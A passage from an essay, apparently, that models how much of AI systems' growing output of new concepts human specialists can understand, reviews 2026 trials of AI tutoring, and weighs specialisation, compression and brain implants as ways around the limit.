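up to a maximum of 1. Coverage is the share of the year's new concepts that at least one person understands.

Suppose there are 100,000 new concepts (m) and 1,000 specialists (n), who each learn 50 of them (h). If overlap between specialists halves the number of different concepts learned (s = ½), together they learn 25,000, or 25% of the total. Each specialist knows only one new concept in 2,000.

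| Change | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Twice as many specialists | 50% |
| Each specialist learns twice as fast | 50% |
| No overlap | 50% |
| Machines produce twice as many concepts | 12.5% |

Removing the overlap would leave every concept with only one human expert, and only the machine could then check that expert's judgement.

People also want to judge claims, which may combine several concepts. If a claim uses three of the new concepts, chosen independently, the chance that people understand all three is 0.25³, or less than 2%. In practice, the chance would be higher because specialists would learn related concepts together.

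Growth in the machines' output, m, matters even more. If m doubled every year and nothing else changed, coverage of each year's new concepts would fall from 25% to below 1% in five years. Doubling h would delay this decline by just one year.

More specialists would cover more concepts between them, but they can't shorten a chain of prerequisites. Suppose a concept is the last in a chain of 200, and a person must learn each one before the next. Someone who learns 50 concepts a year will take four years to reach it. A thousand people learning at that rate will also take four years, because whoever learns the last concept must first learn the other 199. If the machine adds 100 concepts a year to the end of the chain, the learners will be 400 behind when they finish the original 200.

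Jones's comparison of fields suggests that real concepts don't all form one long chain. People also find shortcuts. When Will Sawin simplified the AI proof about unit distances, he removed a delicate argument that readers would otherwise have had to follow. But to find a shorter route, someone first has to understand the long one, or have a machine that can explain it honestly.

### Can AI tutors make people learn faster?

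If AI helps people learn faster, h will rise. Three large trials reported in 2026 give different impressions of how much it helps.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly chose half of the 48 mathematics classrooms to use Google's AI tutor in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons, students worked with the tutor in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Test scores in these classrooms rose 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The uncertainty range for this estimate is 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

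Google and Fab AI equate this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The figure is so large for eight weeks partly because students there usually progress slowly. The lessons also differed from ordinary ones in ways other than the use of AI, so the trial can't show how much the tutor contributed by itself. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

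*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Those who practised on the learning website Khan Academy, with access to its AI tutor, gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per year than students in ordinary remedial lessons. Earlier research on Khan Academy without AI suggests that the practice alone would have produced about the same gain. The students rarely used the tutor, messaging it in only 17% of sessions even when they made mistakes. Only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

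Jing Liu and colleagues at the University of Maryland gave some instructors' classes a chatbot that drew on the course materials. According to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news report, final grades were 4.12 points out of 100 lower in classes with the chatbot than in other classes on the same courses. Across all 2,379 students, the difference was 2.88 points, which could be due to chance. Fewer than 15% of the students with access used the chatbot, and those who did mostly asked for answers or explanations.

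If the chatbot had harmed only its users, each would have had to lose about 28 points for the average to fall by 4.12, which is hard to believe. In Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggests that offering the chatbot may have signalled that AI was acceptable and led students to use other AI tools. The trial had only 30 instructors, so differences between them could also have contributed to the drop.

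AI seems to help more when lessons make students work through problems with it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues) compared practice with and without AI among more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district. Pupils with AI attempted fewer questions but answered them more accurately. A week later, the most promising gains were among pupils who had used AI in exercises they had to master before moving on, though even these were only marginally significant. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also found a benefit when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes.

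However, students do not always need such a structure. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some undergraduates use ordinary AI tools to study an unfamiliar topic. These students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, and the gain was still there a week later, but their essays hardly improved.

AI tutors may help most by making good teaching cheap. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of their programme at about $15 per student a year. Intensive human tutoring, which raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, costs several thousand dollars. AI could therefore raise h for many people who have never had a tutor. It might do less for a grandmaster or a leading mathematician,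 who already has excellent teachers and colleagues.

In all of these trials, the teachers understood the material, and the tests had answers that people could check. A gain in test scores can't be converted into a number of concepts per year. The trials therefore support a modest increase in h, but they don't show how large it would be for concepts that only a machine has learned.

### Ways round the limit

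People don't need to learn every concept a machine has. If a decision depended on 20 new concepts, one of the specialists in the model could learn them in about five months. But somebody has to decide which 20 matter before anyone understands them, and that may be possible only with the machine. The hospital staff who never learned to ask about sleep had a short, useful list of concepts that misled them.

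Dividing the concepts among specialists lets a society understand far more than any of its members, but most people then have to rely on experts for what most of the concepts mean, as Putnam did with "elm". Each concept needs at least two experts who can check each other, which halves the number of concepts a given group can cover. Somebody also has to understand how the specialists' concepts fit together, or the group may approve each part of an argument without noticing that its conclusion doesn't follow.

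Compression could help much more. If one general concept could replace ten narrow ones, the model's 100,000 concepts would shrink to 10,000, and the same specialists could learn them all, with five people for each concept. Temperature is a general concept of this kind. But finding a general concept may take years, and it may have exceptions. People who know only the general concept will tend to miss those exceptions, which may be where the model's judgement is most useful or most needs checking.

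Some people hope to enhance the human brain with implants. Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, has said that people have "a bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow to communicate with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate through an implant at only about 10 bits a second, which a telephone can already handle. If learners already take in far more information than they need to specify what they learn, a faster connection would not help them much. An implant that improved memory or reasoning might, but the devices that Zheng and Meister describe only carry signals into or out of the brain. One of the best could decode imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or about 1.5 bits a second, which greatly helps a paralysed person but is much slower than typing.

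Implants also require surgery and long-term support. Zheng and Meister note that the main companies behind one kind of retinal implant have gone out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.
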